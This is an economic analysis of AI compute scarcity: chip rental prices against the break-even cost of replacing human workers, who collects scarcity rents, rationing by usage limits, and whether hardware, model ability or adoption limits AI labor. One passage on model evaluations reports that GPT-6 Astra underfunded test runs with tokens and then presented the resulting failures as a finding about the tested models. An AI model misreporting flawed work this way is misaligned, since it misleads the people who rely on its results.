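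Efficiency is most likely to ease the limit in jobs where a better answer adds little value. A company that needs to check thousands of routine contracts can switch to a cheaper model as soon as one is accurate enough, and some of that work could move to consumer graphics cards, which S doesn't count. In programming or research, where a better result can be worth far more than the computing it takes, customers have more reason to keep moving to the newest model.

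## Pricing AI labor when hardware is scarce

A company that replaces a $60-an-hour worker with AI could pay about $300 an hour to run one H100e and still break even. In late 2026 it could rent one for $3 to $7 an hour. Rents are far below the break-even price because the least valuable use that still gets chips determines the rent, and many uses are worth only a few dollars per chip-hour. If a system that could do whole jobs appeared tomorrow, rents would probably rise toward the break-even price, then fall as more chips came into service.

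### The most a chip-hour can be worth

A buyer who gives an hour of human work to an AI saves the wage, w. In exchange, the buyer rents h chip-hours at a price of p each and pays c for everything else, such as having a person check the output. The buyer breaks even when p × h + c equals w, so the highest price worth paying is:

**p = (w − c) ÷ h**

Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e running all day could match 7 million workers, which gives an h of about 0.2. The table shows how the ceiling changes with the assumptions.

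| Case | w | c | h | Ceiling per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median | $60 | $0 | 0.2 | $300 |
| Milkweed's estimate of chip time | $60 | $0 | 0.5 | $120 |
| Half of attempts fail, and a person spends six minutes checking each one | $60 | $12 | 0.4 | $120 |
| A lower-paid job | $20 | $0 | 0.2 | $100 |
| Each task takes 100 times as much inference | $60 | $0 | 20 | $3 |

The last row uses Ord's hundredfold increase in inference per task. At today's rents, a system that expensive would barely be worth running except on work that costs far more than $60 an hour.

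The ceiling is as uncertain as the number of workers. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million workers on the same chips implies a ceiling between $17 and $12,500.

Better software raises the ceiling, because each chip-hour then replaces more human work. If software cuts h by a factor of 3.5 in a year, the $300 ceiling becomes $1,050. The ceiling can also fall, because once AI has taken over much of an occupation, the people still looking for that work will accept lower pay, which reduces w.

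### Why chips rent for so much less

Rental prices depend on the chip, the length of the contract and who is measuring. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Prices for newer chips come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the H200 price comes from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the rental market.

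| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Price per H100e-hour | $300 ceiling ÷ price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, actual transactions (October) | $2.74 | $2.74 | 109 |
| H100, advertised (October) | $3.53 | $3.53 | 85 |
| B200 (November) | $9.52 | $3.76 | 80 |
| B300 (November) | $10.85 | $4.29 | 70 |
| H200 (November) | $6.53 | $6.53 | 46 |

The H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100, so part of the difference between their prices is probably due to the prices coming from different indexes and dates. The ceiling is still at least 46 times any of these prices.

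Failed attempts and human checking explain only a small part of the gap. In the table of ceilings, they lower the ceiling from $300 to $120. The gap exists mainly because most customers can't yet turn an extra chip-hour into $60-an-hour work. Companies have to find suitable tasks, reorganize around them and trust the results, and many jobs include tasks that no current model can do. Chip owners therefore rent their remaining capacity to people with less valuable uses. At $2.74 an hour and an h of 0.2, the chips for an hour's worth of human work cost about 55 cents, so even a use worth a dollar an hour can be profitable.

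An AI worker costs 55 cents an hour while few buyers are competing to replace $60-an-hour workers. If many were competing, each would gain by outbidding low-value users for chips, and the price would rise until some buyers no longer saved money. Forecasting the future cost of an AI worker by multiplying today's rent by h therefore assumes that demand for AI labor can grow enormously without affecting the price of chips.

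### Which work gets the chips first

When chips are scarce, an open market gives them to the work with the highest value per chip-hour, which isn't always the best-paid work. The example below uses invented figures.

| Use | Saving per human hour (w − c) | h | Most a buyer would pay per H100e-hour | H100e wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | $90 | 0.2 | $450 | 1 million |
| Customer service | $24 | 0.1 | $240 | 2 million |
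| Legal research | $80 | 0.5 | $160 | 2 million |
| Office administration | $30 | 0.5 | $60 | 10 million |
| Scientific research with long reasoning | $100 | 5 | $20 | 10 million |
| Personal assistants | $1 | 0.2 | $5 | 50 million |

Customer service gets chips before legal research because it needs only one-fifth as much computing per hour of work. Scientific research saves the most money per human hour, but it ranks fifth for chips because each hour of work uses so much chip time.

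With 4 million H100e available, there is enough hardware to meet all the demand from programming and customer service, and half the demand from legal research. Legal researchers compete with one another for the last chips, so everyone pays $160, including the programmers who would have paid $450. The price falls to $20 with 20 million H100e and to $5 with 40 million.

Chip owners as a group can bring in less money by adding chips. In this example, 4 million H100e bring in $640 million an hour, while 20 million bring in $400 million. Any one owner still gains by adding chips, because the lower price mostly reduces other owners' revenue.

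The ceiling of $300 an hour could apply only to a small fleet. At that price, all 44 million H100e probably running at the end of 2026 would cost about $116 trillion a year to rent, roughly the world's annual economic output.

### When the rent reaches cost

In a competitive market, rents should eventually fall to the cost of supplying another chip-hour. Epoch AI's figures for data center construction give a rough estimate of that cost. The table assumes that servers last six years and buildings last 15. It also assumes that investors want a 10% return on the money they have not yet recovered, which averages half of the original $38 billion.

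| Yearly cost of one gigawatt of IT power | |
|---|---|
| Servers and networking ($26 billion over six years) | $4.3 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment ($12 billion over 15 years) | $0.8 billion |
| Electricity | $1.2 billion |
| Return to investors | $1.9 billion |
| **Total** | **$8.2 billion** |

A gigawatt powers about 478,000 GB200s, so the cost is about $2 per chip-hour, or 80 cents per H100e-hour, if tenants use every hour, and about $2.80 per chip-hour if they use only 70% of the hours. A B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, three to five times as much. Part of the difference compensates owners for the risk that rental prices will collapse before the chips wear out, and new chips may also cost more than they did when Epoch AI made its estimate. But a gap this large suggests that most of the rental price was scarcity rent.

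How soon rents fall to cost depends on how much more work buyers order as AI labor gets cheaper. As before, let e be the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls 1%. If the chip stock grows g-fold a year and software lets each chip do G times as much work, the supply of AI labor grows by g × G. Each year, the rent then changes by a factor of:

**G × (g × G)^(−1/e)**

The term in parentheses lowers the rent because there is more AI labor to sell. The first G raises the rent because each chip-hour produces more of that labor. The table starts when rents are at the $300 ceiling and there are no longer enough $60 jobs to keep them there. In the table, the chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year and software gains are 3.5-fold a year.

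| e | Price of an hour's worth of AI work after one year | Rent per H100e-hour after one year | Time for the rent to fall to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.80 | $14 | 2 years |
| 1 | $7 | $120 | 6 years |
| 1.5 | $14 | $250 | 29 years |
| 2 | $20 | $355 | Never |

AI labor gets much cheaper in every row of the table, but chips don't. If e is above about 1.7, rents rise even though the number of chips more than doubles every year. Nobody has measured e for a system that can do whole jobs, and e would probably change as AI took over more of the economy, so the later years of the table are only illustrative. Still, forecasters can't assume that a growing fleet will quickly eliminate scarcity rents.

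### Who collects the scarcity rent

The difference between what AI work is worth and what it costs can go to customers, developers, chip owners, or the companies that make chips and memory. The rough division of a $60 hour below uses the $6 that Milkweed's sources paid for model use, the B200's rental price, and the cost estimate above.

| Who gets it | Share of a $60 hour |
|---|---|
| The customer, as savings | $54.00 |
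| The AI developer, before research and other costs | $5.25 |
| The chip owner, above cost | $0.60 |
| Cost of supplying the chips | $0.15 |

These figures come from different models and dates, so only their relative sizes matter. About half of the amount in the last row goes to servers and networking, including the profits of Nvidia and the memory makers.

The customer's large share fits what *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), argues: users were earning a huge return on the tokens they bought. Developers were also doing well, with Anthropic's annualized revenue rising from $9 billion to more than $44 billion in the first four months of 2026.

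The division depends on who faces competition. If one developer has the only system that can do a job, it can charge customers nearly $60 and still rent chips at the ordinary price. If several developers have equally good systems, they cut prices to win customers and bid up chip rents, which moves the money to customers and chip owners. Open models add to this pressure. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that tracks chip rents, finds that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model.

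Suppliers of a scarce part can take a share of the profits from scarcity by raising its price. Memory makers have done this most clearly. The price of DRAM, the type of chip used to make high-bandwidth memory, rose tenfold in the year to July 2026, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. Shares in Micron, a memory maker, less than doubled, which suggests that investors didn't expect the high prices to last. Nvidia also has much to lose if scarcity eases. The bank Mizuho estimated that if Nvidia's prices fell by 4% to 13%, its earnings per share in fiscal 2029 would fall by about 6% to 18%.

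Contracts also affect who collects the scarcity rent. A developer that signed a five-year lease at $2 an hour collects it when the market price rises to $4. If the price then drops to $1, the lease benefits the chip owner at the developer's expense. Two developers with identical chips and customers can therefore have very different profits.

Price changes can show where money is going, but they are easy to misread. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November 2026 while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. Chip owners may have been taking a larger share at Anthropic's expense, or Anthropic may have needed less computing per token, since the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has been falling by about 47% a quarter.

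### Rationing without raising the price

AI companies often deal with shortages by limiting use instead of raising prices. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut usage limits at peak hours and given customers incentives to work at other times. A lower limit raises the effective price of a subscription even if the advertised price stays the same. If a $200 monthly plan goes from 100 million tokens to 60 million, each token costs 67% more.

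Ornn points out that developers can reset subscription usage allowances whenever they like, so the posted price per token is what a customer pays for additional use. This makes it a better measure of scarcity than the subscription price. It still doesn't reflect unmet demand from customers who would pay the posted price but can't get enough capacity.

Companies have several other ways to ration:

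- **Priority tiers.** OpenAI added a $200 ChatGPT plan alongside its $20 one. Customers who value the service most pay for more of it, so tiers work partly like a higher price.
- **Slower service.** Once a rack is near its maximum output, each extra user slows down all the others. The operator can admit everyone by making everyone wait.
- **Waiting lists.** In April 2026, buyers of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, faced delivery dates as late as the middle of the year, according to Parameter, a financial news site.
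- **Employers' budgets.** Some of Apple's software engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

Shifting work to off-peak hours can raise the total amount of AI labor because it uses chips that would otherwise be idle. The other methods mostly determine who gets that labor. A waiting list gives chips to whoever ordered first, and a uniform limit applies equally to a programmer's most valuable request and a request for a joke. Under either method, a given number of chips produces less value than if they went to the highest bidders.

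Developers may accept this to keep customers who would leave after a sudden price rise. Epoch AI still expects a persistent shortage to divide the market, with the largest models going to productive uses such as coding and everyday users moving to smaller models.

### Human wages in an economy that runs on compute

The price ceiling is the most a chip-hour could cost at a given wage. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) instead examines what people would earn once computers could do every job, and concludes that the value of the computing needed to replace a worker would determine the worker's wage.

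Restrepo's model has two main premises. The first is that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute, although some work may take a great deal. The second is that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound. People and computers can both do each kind of work, and the amount done is:

**Work done = hours of human labor + compute used ÷ compute needed per human hour**

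Suppose a person does an hour of work that would otherwise take h chip-hours. Those chips can now do something else. If each chip-hour adds A dollars to output elsewhere, the person's hour is worth A × h. An employer won't pay more, because the chips would be cheaper, and competition among employers prevents the wage from staying lower. The wage is therefore:

**Wage = A × h**

This is the ceiling formula with c set to zero. A person who can do several kinds of work earns the most in the one with the highest h, where computers are least efficient. If a chip-hour is worth $30, a job with an h of 0.2 pays $6 an hour and one with an h of 2 pays $60.

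Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, though people can still do some of it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than A × h, because employers would automate it if it paid more.

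Total wages don't fall below their pre-AI level in this model. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. A competitive economy already puts them to their most productive use, so together they must earn at least that much. Individual workers can still earn much less than before, and labor's share of total income goes to zero as compute grows.

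Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 10¹⁶, the brains of three billion workers have about 340 times the computing power of the AI chips running at the end of 2026. If the chips' total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match the workers' in a little over six years, and the model's upper limit on labor's share would then be one half. At 10¹⁸, it would take more than 11 years.

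Scarce hardware makes the change more gradual. If AI could do every task but chips were limited, companies would first automate the tasks that need the least compute. The value of a chip-hour would start high and decline, and wages would change without sudden jumps, though they would fall temporarily as workers left newly automated tasks. If chips were plentiful and the algorithms were the limit, companies would automate each task as soon as a model could do it. Once companies had automated the last task in a worker's occupation, the wage would drop at once to the value of the compute that could replace the worker.

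The formula doesn't describe wages today. At current rents, it gives a wage of around 55 cents an hour for a worker with an h of 0.2. People earn far more than that because AI can't do every part of their jobs. If AI could, demand for chips would raise A, which would raise the predicted wage.

There are several objections to the result, and Restrepo anticipates some of them:

- **Physical work.** Many jobs need a body. Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines when necessary and, for this work, treats compute as a bundle of energy and computing. This leaves out the time it would take to build the machines.
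- **Human contact.** People may want a human therapist. Restrepo replies that a much more capable AI could make up for the missing human touch, at a high cost in compute. This seems less convincing for work that people value because a person does it.
- **Comparative advantage.** Economists often argue that people will keep the jobs in which they are relatively best, even if AI is better at everything. Restrepo answers that growth requires more of every kind of bottleneck work, and a fixed number of people can't supply it. AI must therefore do some of each.
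- **Other scarce resources.** The argument about total wages assumes that only labor and compute are scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if people need land or energy that AI companies can outbid them for. The reply is that AI would help expand these supplies, and that wages and the income from land and other scarce resources would still rise when added together.

The last objection is the most serious during rapid construction, and data centers and households already compete for electricity in some regions. The model also assumes competitive markets, but a handful of companies own most AI chips. If they restricted supply to keep rents high, replacing workers would cost more and the cap on wages would be higher, but the economy would produce less. Restrepo has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

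### The rental market in 2026

Parameter reports that the rental price of an H100 rose nearly 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by early April 2026. Epoch AI wrote on May 20 that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% in 2026, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes.

Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 showed that a large buyer would pay up to $15 billion a year for compute, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. If all of that were for Colossus 1's 300,000 H100e, the price would be $5.70 per H100e-hour, nearly three times what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. The actual rate is lower because the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

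The market was still tight in early November, when The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that companies that rent chips to run models for others were struggling to find enough capacity. By late November, H100 rents were nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). The Chinese-language newspaper added that some analysts attributed the rise to tight credit, perhaps because companies that couldn't borrow to buy new chips kept renting old ones. The transaction prices rose by a similar 61%, from $1.70 to $2.74.

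The first clear signs that prices were cooling came on November 24, in a SemiAnalysis report. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price.

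Around the end of the month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a summary by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, said he had leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average price.

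On December 3, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers knew of startups quietly subletting capacity. One was a well-known company with tens of millions of dollars in monthly revenue, according to Faisal's *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (2026). The resale market was still small, and some of the surplus capacity was idle between training runs.

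Prices also fell on Ornn's rental index, but by less than the contract figures suggest. The B200's rent fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24, the H200's was down 16% from its recent peak, and the B300's had fallen 24% since mid-October. After its decline, the B200 still rented for 48% more than in late August. EconoTimes reported that in the week to November 28, the B300 fell another 5.7%, while the B200 rose 4.7% and the H100 and H200 also rose. Elon Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut but said rents for large training clusters were still rising. As a seller, he had an interest in saying so.

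Long contracts probably fell more than hourly rents because their prices depend on expected future rents. Suppose the market expected rents to stay level for three years, and then the price of a three-year lease dropped 35%. If first-year rents were unchanged, expected rents for the second and third years would have fallen by about half. In June, JPMorgan had forecast a large increase in supply, with AI chip shipments rising from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

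Some of the reported causes don't indicate a global surplus of chips. New US rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, so some of those chips became available to American customers, which lowers US rents without adding to the world's stock. Delays in building data centers can leave servers unsold even when chips in operation are scarce, because buyers have nowhere to install them. Higher borrowing costs reduce what startups can pay for chips, regardless of customer demand. By early December, the evidence showed that autumn's extreme prices were ending, especially for small renters, but rents were still far above the cost of supply.

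### What the chips would have to earn

Chip owners and developers are building for much higher revenue than they have now. Li and Bye estimate that developers could earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if 20% of the computing power that companies can build with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 served paying customers at current prices. That would pay the wages of 22 to 44 million full-time workers at $60 an hour. By comparison, if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

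The estimate can be converted into revenue per chip. Companies are on course to buy about 137 million H100e over the three years, and 20% of that is about 27 million.

| Annual revenue | Revenue per serving H100e-hour |
|---|---|
| $5.3 trillion | $22 |
| $2.6 trillion | $11 |
| $1 trillion (current trend) | $4.20 |

Revenue of $11 to $22 per H100e-hour is well below the $120 to $300 that replacing $60-an-hour workers could justify. If AI could do enough of that work, customers would save money at current prices.

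However, selling so much AI labor would probably lower its price. One reader objected that prices for model use have been falling by about half every quarter. Price cuts that come from better software needn't reduce revenue per chip, because each chip can then serve more tokens. But customers would have to buy all those extra tokens, and Li and Bye warn that there may be more agents than there is work for them to do.

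If revenue only follows the current trend, each H100e used to serve customers will earn developers about $4.20 an hour, little more than the $3.76 that B200s rented for in late November. Developers would have almost nothing left for research or profit unless rents fell or they used fewer chips to serve customers.

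## Testing whether hardware is the limit that binds

In late 2026, more chips would probably have let customers do more with AI, but AI would have replaced few additional workers as a result. Many buyers wanted more capacity than they could get. But the best models still fell short of professional standards on many kinds of work, and companies were slow to reorganize around them. Whether hardware is the binding constraint therefore depends on which output a forecaster is predicting.

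### How to run the test

Hardware is a binding constraint if customers would buy 10% more chip capacity tomorrow at today's price and get more work done with it. To apply this test, a forecaster has to pick a customer, a task and a month. The forecaster also has to define "work done", because a company can use twice as many tokens without releasing any more software.

The test has to hold the price fixed because people would find a use for almost any number of chips if they were cheap enough. But when chips are scarce, the price can rise until the queue disappears and nobody would buy more at that price. The forecaster therefore also has to compare the price with the cost of supply. If the price is far above cost, owners could cut it enough to find users for the new chips and still make money.

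The next step is to keep the number of chips the same and imagine a more capable model, or a customer that reorganizes faster. If either change would also raise output, hardware isn't the only limit.

| Sign | What it suggests | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Customers wait for capacity at the posted price | Hardware is the limit | Buyers place the same order with several suppliers, or want only the newest chips |
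| Developers cut usage limits at busy hours | Hardware is the limit at those hours | Flat monthly fees encourage use that customers wouldn't pay for by the token |
| Prices stay well above cost | Hardware is the limit | There are few sellers, or owners want a premium for risk |
| Machines sit idle | Something else is the limit | It is night, or the user is between training runs |
| Sellers can't find buyers for capacity | Something else is the limit | The chips have no power or building, or don't suit buyers' software |

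Microsoft's results for the quarter that ended in September 2026 are close to a real-world version of the test. Its engineers freed up computing capacity and moved it to Foundry, the company's platform for AI models and applications. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that management gave this as one reason for the quarter's strong results, and that token prices for high-quality models were higher than expected. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said customer demand still exceeded what Microsoft could supply.

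Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood said this was because some outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, though lower spending can also mean weak demand. Microsoft benefits from appearing to have more customers than it can serve, so its statements about demand are weaker evidence than its sales.

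Metered sales are especially useful evidence because the customer pays for each additional unit. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that use of paid credits for AI agents on GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, more than doubled. The number of customers using metered billing for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew more than 75% in the quarter. But some of that growth may come from changes in how Microsoft bills. Chip rents far above cost also suggest that hardware was a limit, while the servers left unsold in late November are evidence that the shortage was easing.

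### What token use can and can't show

Forecasters often compare the number of tokens people use with the number chips could serve. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. That total was growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expected capacity to serve a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold. Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was near or had already begun.

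If those growth rates continue, the time until use fills the available capacity is:

**Years = ln(capacity ÷ use) ÷ ln(growth of use ÷ growth of capacity)**

The 5 billion figure probably includes input tokens, so the table compares it with all the tokens that the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could read and write while running Kimi K2.6.

| Tokens read and written per request | Capacity, tokens per second | Share in use | Years until full |
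|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 180 billion | 3% | 3.3 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 156 billion | 3% | 3.2 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 65 billion | 8% | 2.4 |

On a like-for-like comparison, the racks are 3% full. A common error is to compare the 5 billion tokens per second with output capacity alone, which is 6 billion for medium requests and makes the racks look more than 80% full.

The table suggests a shortage in 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic was already cutting usage limits at peak hours in 2026. Larger models could explain much of the difference. If the average token took five times as much computing as one from Kimi K2.6, and developers used half the racks for research, average use would fill 28% to 78% of the remaining capacity. In the longest-request case, traffic 50% above average at busy hours would then overload the racks. These adjustments are guesses, and small models, which handle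 many simple requests, would lower the share of capacity in use.

The tenfold growth is also weaker evidence of a shortage than it appears, because providers count the tokens they serve, and they can't serve more than their hardware allows. If use grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, either many chips had been idle or the average token came to need about a third as much hardware to serve. Software gains, estimated from open models at around 3.5-fold a year, could account for the whole difference.

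Part of the growth may also come from agents rereading earlier text. If a service goes from 1 billion tokens a second, all new, to 10 billion, 90% of which it has already processed, its token use grows tenfold but it still processes only 1 billion new tokens a second.

Epoch AI based a second estimate of demand on the most intensive users. About 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, or 14 million people, used AI daily in 2025. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple's reported allowance of up to $300 a day would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all 14 million engineers used tokens at these two rates, demand would be 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second.

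The top of that range would use about two thirds of the racks' output capacity for medium requests. Epoch AI notes that this demand would be hard to meet if requests averaged 128,000 tokens, because the racks could then produce only 500 million output tokens per second. But longer requests cost more, so $300 would then buy fewer output tokens.

Price also limits this demand. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, their employers would pay about $1 trillion a year. The leading developers' combined revenue would not reach that rate until the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. An allowance is also a maximum, and most engineers presumably spend less. The estimate is therefore better read as what engineers might use if their employers thought it worth the money.

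### Whether the models are good enough

Tests that hold AI to an employer's standards provide the best evidence that ability is the limit. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

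More chips wouldn't have fixed some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

In November, Epoch AI published a new round of results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A model that scores 82% may save less than 82% of the labor, because a person still has to find its errors and the remaining requirements may be the hardest ones.

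The trial covers one small research organization, and testers in other fields have reached different conclusions. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks before its release and described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers." If that is right, ability is no longer the main limit in much of software. The business professor Ethan Mollick takes a position in between. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he considers the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, with important gaps.

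AI's ability to do a particular task can also change quickly. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

More computing can sometimes make up for a lack of ability, because many models give better answers when they reason for longer. A forecaster can check whether it does by running the same task at several reasoning settings. Hardware is the limit if the work meets the standard at ten times the tokens but the customer can't get or afford that many, and ability is the limit if the work fails at every setting.

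Even when a model can reach the required standard, it may not be worth paying for. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that accuracy is the binding constraint on automation because each improvement costs more than the last. Suppose a task takes $100 of labor. A fairly accurate system costs $5 and saves $80 in labor, while a nearly perfect one costs $50 and saves $95. The company gains $75 from the first and $45 from the second, so it chooses the first and has a person do the rest. If both systems became 90% cheaper, it would gain $79.50 from the first and $90 from the second, so it would choose the second.

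Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to 420 tasks that involve computer vision. They estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of the labor cost of those tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if the whole economy can use the same system. The costs they count include training data and model development, so more inference chips would help less than the $100 example suggests.

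### Whether organizations can use them

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Two of them made the broader case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

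This argument holds even if models are very capable. A hospital with a perfect diagnostic system would still have to decide who is responsible for the system's decisions, change its procedures and persuade its doctors to rely on it. Extra chips would do little to speed up this work.

The rental market partly supports both sides. If slow adoption limited every use of AI, chips would sit idle and rents would fall to cost, which hadn't happened by early December 2026. But rents were far below the break-even price for replacing $60-an-hour workers, which suggests that limits on ability and adoption held back the more valuable uses.

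Those who expect faster change can reply that a system able to do whole jobs could also do much of the reorganizing, including writing the new procedures, moving the records and training the staff. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Individuals are already adopting AI quickly. Stewart reports in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled. This reply is strongest for work done entirely on computers and weaker for clinical trials, in which doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients.

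Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as permanent. For example, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing. If so, removing an organizational limit would create new demand for chips.

### The work that AI doesn't speed up

Faster work on one part of a job can leave people waiting for the other parts. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A simple model shows how both could be true. If coding takes a share s of the work needed for a release, and AI makes coding m times as fast, then:

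**Releases compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ m)**

With m at 2.8, a 180% increase, releases rise by 30% if s is about 0.36. The other 64% of the work might include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If doubling the number of chips then doubled coding speed, releases would rise by only another 9%. Even instant coding would raise releases to at most 56% above the original level.

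The calculation assumes that all the extra code is meant for release and that the other work stays the same. AI could also speed up reviewing and testing, in which case more chips would raise releases by much more than 9%.

Security work has a similar problem. Linford (2026) reports in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the US National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. If testing and installing fixes is the slow part, using more chips to find flaws only makes the backlog longer.

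Physical work sets another limit. Mollick's definition of AGI leaves out dealing with the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks. If an electrician spends a quarter of the week on quotes and invoices, AI could take over all of that work and free enough time for a third more wiring. Any further gain would require robots or more electricians.

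Developers' decisions can also limit AI labor. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans but restricted Mythos 5.2, a version without the same safeguards, to vetted groups. More chips wouldn't give anyone else access to Mythos. Outsiders can't always tell why a company holds a model back, since a developer short of chips might also limit access to an expensive model. If approved users can run the model as much as they want while others can't buy access at any price, hardware probably isn't the reason.

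### How the answer changes

Different customers can face different limits on the same day.

| Customer and task | What would get more done |
|---|---|
| A programmer who reaches a usage limit on a busy afternoon | More chips |
| The same programmer that night, with code waiting for review | Faster review |
| A research group that needs publishable reports | A more capable model |
| A drug company with a promising compound | Faster clinical trials |
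| An office with routine work that isn't worth the price of a top model | A cheaper model or cheaper chips |

The last case may be common. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks, and they expect AI's effects to become even more uneven. Whether hardware is the limit can also change within weeks. In late October Microsoft said it couldn't meet demand, and by early December some startups were subletting servers they didn't need.

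A much better system could make hardware the limit on replacing workers too. The amount of AI labor in use is the smaller of what the chips can support and what customers are ready to hand over:

**AI labor in use = min(W, workers × share of work AI can do × share of that work handed over)**

About 44 million H100e were probably running at the end of 2026. If a fifth of them serve paying customers and each supports ten worker-equivalents, as in the original example, the hardware can support 88 million worker-equivalents (W). Now suppose that AI can do 2% of the work of the world's billion knowledge workers to the required standard, and that employers have given it a quarter of that work. Then only 5 million worker-equivalents are in use. The rest of the chips can still be busy with chats and other low-priced uses, so chip rents can stay above cost.

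If a new system can do 60% of the work, the most that employers could hand over rises to 600 million worker-equivalents. The table shows how much of that the chips could support if their number grows 2.5-fold a year and software gains are 3.5-fold.

| Tokens needed per job | At once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original example | 15% | All of it | All of it |
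| Ten times as many | 1.5% | 13% | All of it |

In the first case, hardware becomes the limit only if employers hand over more than 15% of the work within months. If they take a year, the chips will already be able to support all of the work. In the second case, hardware is the limit if employers hand over more than 1.5% of the work at once or more than 13% after a year. Whether hardware limits a new system therefore depends on how much computing each job needs and how fast employers adopt the system compared with how fast capacity grows.

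## Assigning scarce AI labor to AI research

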